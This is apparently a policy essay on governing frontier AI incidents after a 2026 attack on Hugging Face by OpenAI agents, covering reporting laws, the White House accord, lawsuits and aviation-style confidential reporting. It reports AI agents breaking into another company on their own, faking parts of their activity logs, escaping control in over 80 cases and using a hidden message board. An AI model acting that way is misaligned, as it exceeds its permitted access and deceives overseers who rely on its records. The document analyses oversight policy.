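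Responsible Care differed from INPO partly in its design. INPO's inspectors came from outside the plant, compared it with every other plant, and reported to people whose opinion the plant's chief executive cared about. A bad grade could cost money, and a regulator could close the plant. Responsible Care had none of this in its first decade, and its members did not have to hire outside auditors until the 2000s.

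Cooperation was also easier for nuclear operators than for chemical firms. Nuclear operators ran similar reactors and mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so helping another utility did little harm to their own business. Chemical firms made thousands of different products and often competed with each other. AI developers are somewhere in between, since their models resemble one another but they compete fiercely for the same customers.

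### Reporting laws that the attack did not trigger

After July 2026, the closest thing AI developers had to a regulator was a few state laws and the European Union. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies that definition to assess whether OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face.

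Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, at least bodily injury, so they do not apply. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to produce it and demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the attack might meet some of these conditions but doubted that it met them all, with the higher risk of catastrophe being the hardest to demonstrate.

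The state agreed that OpenAI had no duty to report. On 10 August an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Later that month, METR's outside review found that some agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This finding makes deception easier to establish than it was when the official spoke, but it is still debatable whether the attack showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

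Arnold and Llerena object that the law has the order backwards, because an official often can't tell whether a model deceived anyone, or how dangerous the event was, without the details a report is supposed to provide. They would require developers to report any unexpected event that reveals advanced hacking or biological abilities or a failure of safeguards, including in unreleased models. They would let a developer send a short notice first and the full account once it has the problem under control.

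| Rule | Main duty | In force | Did the July attack trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | January 2026 | No, according to the state |
| New York RAISE Act | Report the same incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | Too early to apply |
| Illinois SB 315 | Report the same incidents; independent audit every year from 2028 | January 2027 | Too early to apply |
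| EU AI Act | Report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Arguable |

A break-in at another company fits the European reporting duty much better than California's. The AI Act's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, and up to 15 days for some other harms. But the Act covers models on the European market. GPT-5.6 Sol was public, but OpenAI never meant to release the experimental model that did most of the hacking.

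California State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. It would have required yearly outside audits, and its definition of an incident expressly included a model acting on its own. But the definition also required a greater risk of critical harm, so OpenAI's lawyers might have had a similar argument. The audits would probably have made more difference than the reporting rule, since an auditor might have asked what staff did about the alerts in May and June.

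In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request makes sense if AI developers share a reputation. OpenAI had already disclosed its failure and was paying for new monitoring, so a law that made its rivals do the same would cost it relatively little. The request may also have been sincere, and the state would benefit from the reports either way.

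Only one of the state laws, Illinois's, is new since the attack. The governor signed it in July 2026, too soon for the incident to have influenced its text much. The law firm Morrison Foerster says it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers.

### The White House accord

The federal government chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to test them, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws" over time. *White House,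 major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it. He planned a board of about ten people to oversee it.

Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as a path to self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The accord is better designed than early Responsible Care because it includes outside auditors, but it falls short of INPO because each company hires its own auditor. INPO's members also paid for their inspectors, but no utility could replace them with friendlier ones, and a single organization could compare all the plants.

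*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) warned that AI audits could become a checkbox exercise. It proposed rules to stop developers from shopping for lenient auditors, and a government-backed body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It also called for auditors to examine how a company makes safety decisions and uses unreleased models, as well as the products it sells. An audit covering only ChatGPT would have missed everything important about the July incident.

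The companies have since agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and to settle standards for their controls and a schedule for board reviews in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They will therefore choose their auditors before agreeing on the standards to audit against. That could work well if the auditors help write the standards, or badly if each company picks a firm that will accept whatever standard the company prefers.

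The accord also has no regulator that can shut down a developer's operations. The federal government arranged the accord, but Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety, so a developer that ignores it has more to fear from state officials, courts and its own customers than from the federal government.

### What the industry's own bodies do

The developers already had a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, before the attack. In March 2025, its members, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to tell one another about weaknesses in their models, threats to those models and dangerous capabilities. The forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) reports that members had exchanged such information and used it to improve their safeguards. The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how much they contain. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting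 Government Notifications* (2025) says the details of how members use the agreement are unclear, and reports finding no framework at OpenAI for reporting serious incidents.

The Forum did not prevent a repeat of what happened with the valve at Davis-Besse. Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI's public announcement, which suggests that it learned of the danger from the news. A better agreement might not have helped, because OpenAI's leaders did not know about the message board and so could not have told other companies about it.

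Another group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, formed within a week of OpenAI's disclosure. Nvidia launched it with more than 40 organizations, which promised to share tools for protecting software and AI agents. Hugging Face had used Chinese models to defend itself because the restrictions on American frontier models blocked hacking work. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee, calls the alliance mostly a lobbying effort for models that anyone can download. The alliance has little in common with INPO, because its members did not promise to let anyone inspect their conduct.

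### Reports that teach and reports that pile up

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) is the most useful guide to what a reporting system for AI should look like. It compares nine American industries, from nuclear power and aviation to pesticides and dams, and finds that a reporting system can aim at learning or at holding firms to account, but few manage both. People won't report a mistake if they expect to be fined for doing so, so an industry may need a separate system for each aim.

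Mandatory reporting works best for severe harm, and it can change behavior. One study found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10 percent. But companies exploit vague or badly drafted rules. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then did not report them even when thieves had also taken the key. Carmakers facing unclear federal requirements denied that defects were safety problems, and in one case later recalled cars for the same defect.

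Severe harm is also too rare for developers to learn much from it alone. In one hospital study, less than 1 percent of reported incidents caused major harm and 82 percent caused none. By that standard, the American state laws are built mainly for accountability, since they require reports of the rare disasters that everybody would hear about anyway, but not of most near misses. Other developers would have learned a great deal from the message board in May and June 2026, but no state law clearly required OpenAI to report it.

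How officials use incident reports matters as much as who must file them. Twenty-two federal agencies run at least 45 sometimes overlapping requirements to report cybersecurity incidents, which makes the reports hard to combine. The three states have avoided some of this problem by using the same definition, although they have also copied its gaps. SB 53 lets California accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule, if one is ever adopted. It also requires the Office of Emergency Services to omit from its reports to the legislature anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. The developers' own reports need contain little more than a date and a short summary, Arnold and Llerena note, so an engineer at another company could learn almost nothing from them.

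### Lawsuits and the fear of them

Courts have moved faster than legislatures. By the end of September, a nonprofit and a law firm had filed a class action against OpenAI under California's computer crime law, arguing that the company is responsible for the break-in even though its agents acted on their own. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena around the beginning of October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Reports at the time also described a wider Federal Trade Commission investigation of several developers.

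On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable". *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the complaint's allegations that OpenAI ignored signs its agents were escaping, misled the public about its safeguards and answered subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly, and that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major developer had found. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

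Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 or more cases in which OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents counted as one violation, the total would be about $200,000, which is trivial for a company with $10 billion in quarterly revenue. The court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. An order governing how OpenAI may test its models would matter more, because it could be as binding as a regulation. The suit also shows that a state can act on an AI incident without an AI law, since an old consumer law might apply where the reporting law did not.

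The main worry about lawsuits is that they discourage disclosure, as the figure of 80 illustrates. According to the complaint, OpenAI officials gave the figure to the attorney general's office themselves, and it then became evidence against the company. Other developers' lawyers have probably noticed. Wei and Heim report that fear of liability is among the most common reasons people give for not reporting, and that some firms keep fewer records so that nobody can use them in court. A developer that kept fewer records would learn less from its own failures and tell outsiders less.

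Since 1975, pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports of mistakes and hazards to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system for the FAA, and because NASA doesn't regulate airlines, it has no reason to punish anyone. It removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally can't use the reports in enforcement. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it. The system has received more than two million reports and has identified hazards that nobody had reported elsewhere.

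The protection stops short of an amnesty because it doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and passengers can still sue. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes to find out what happened rather than to punish anyone, and federal law keeps its conclusions about the cause out of civil trials. Airlines therefore still take part in investigations even though they face lawsuits.

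The system has proved hard to copy. When the railroads' regulator set up a version, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 railroads joined, and some of those later left because they thought it wasn't working. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would do much better. Competition discourages developers from sharing, and unions helped run some of aviation's other reporting programs, but AI developers' staff have almost none.

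Confidentiality would also be difficult, because there are so few frontier developers. A report that about 1,200 agents had found a secret message board during a hacking test would identify its author even without a name. But aviation's reports come mostly from individuals, and developers employ thousands of engineers. Someone on call on 27 June could have described the alert to a body with no power to fine OpenAI, and that body could then have warned every developer to check its test environments. Such a body would have to protect employees from their employers as well as from regulators, since OpenAI's October dismissals will have made some employees wary of talking to outsiders. It would also need the technical skill to tell a dangerous alert from a routine one, which OpenAI's responders failed to do on 27 June.
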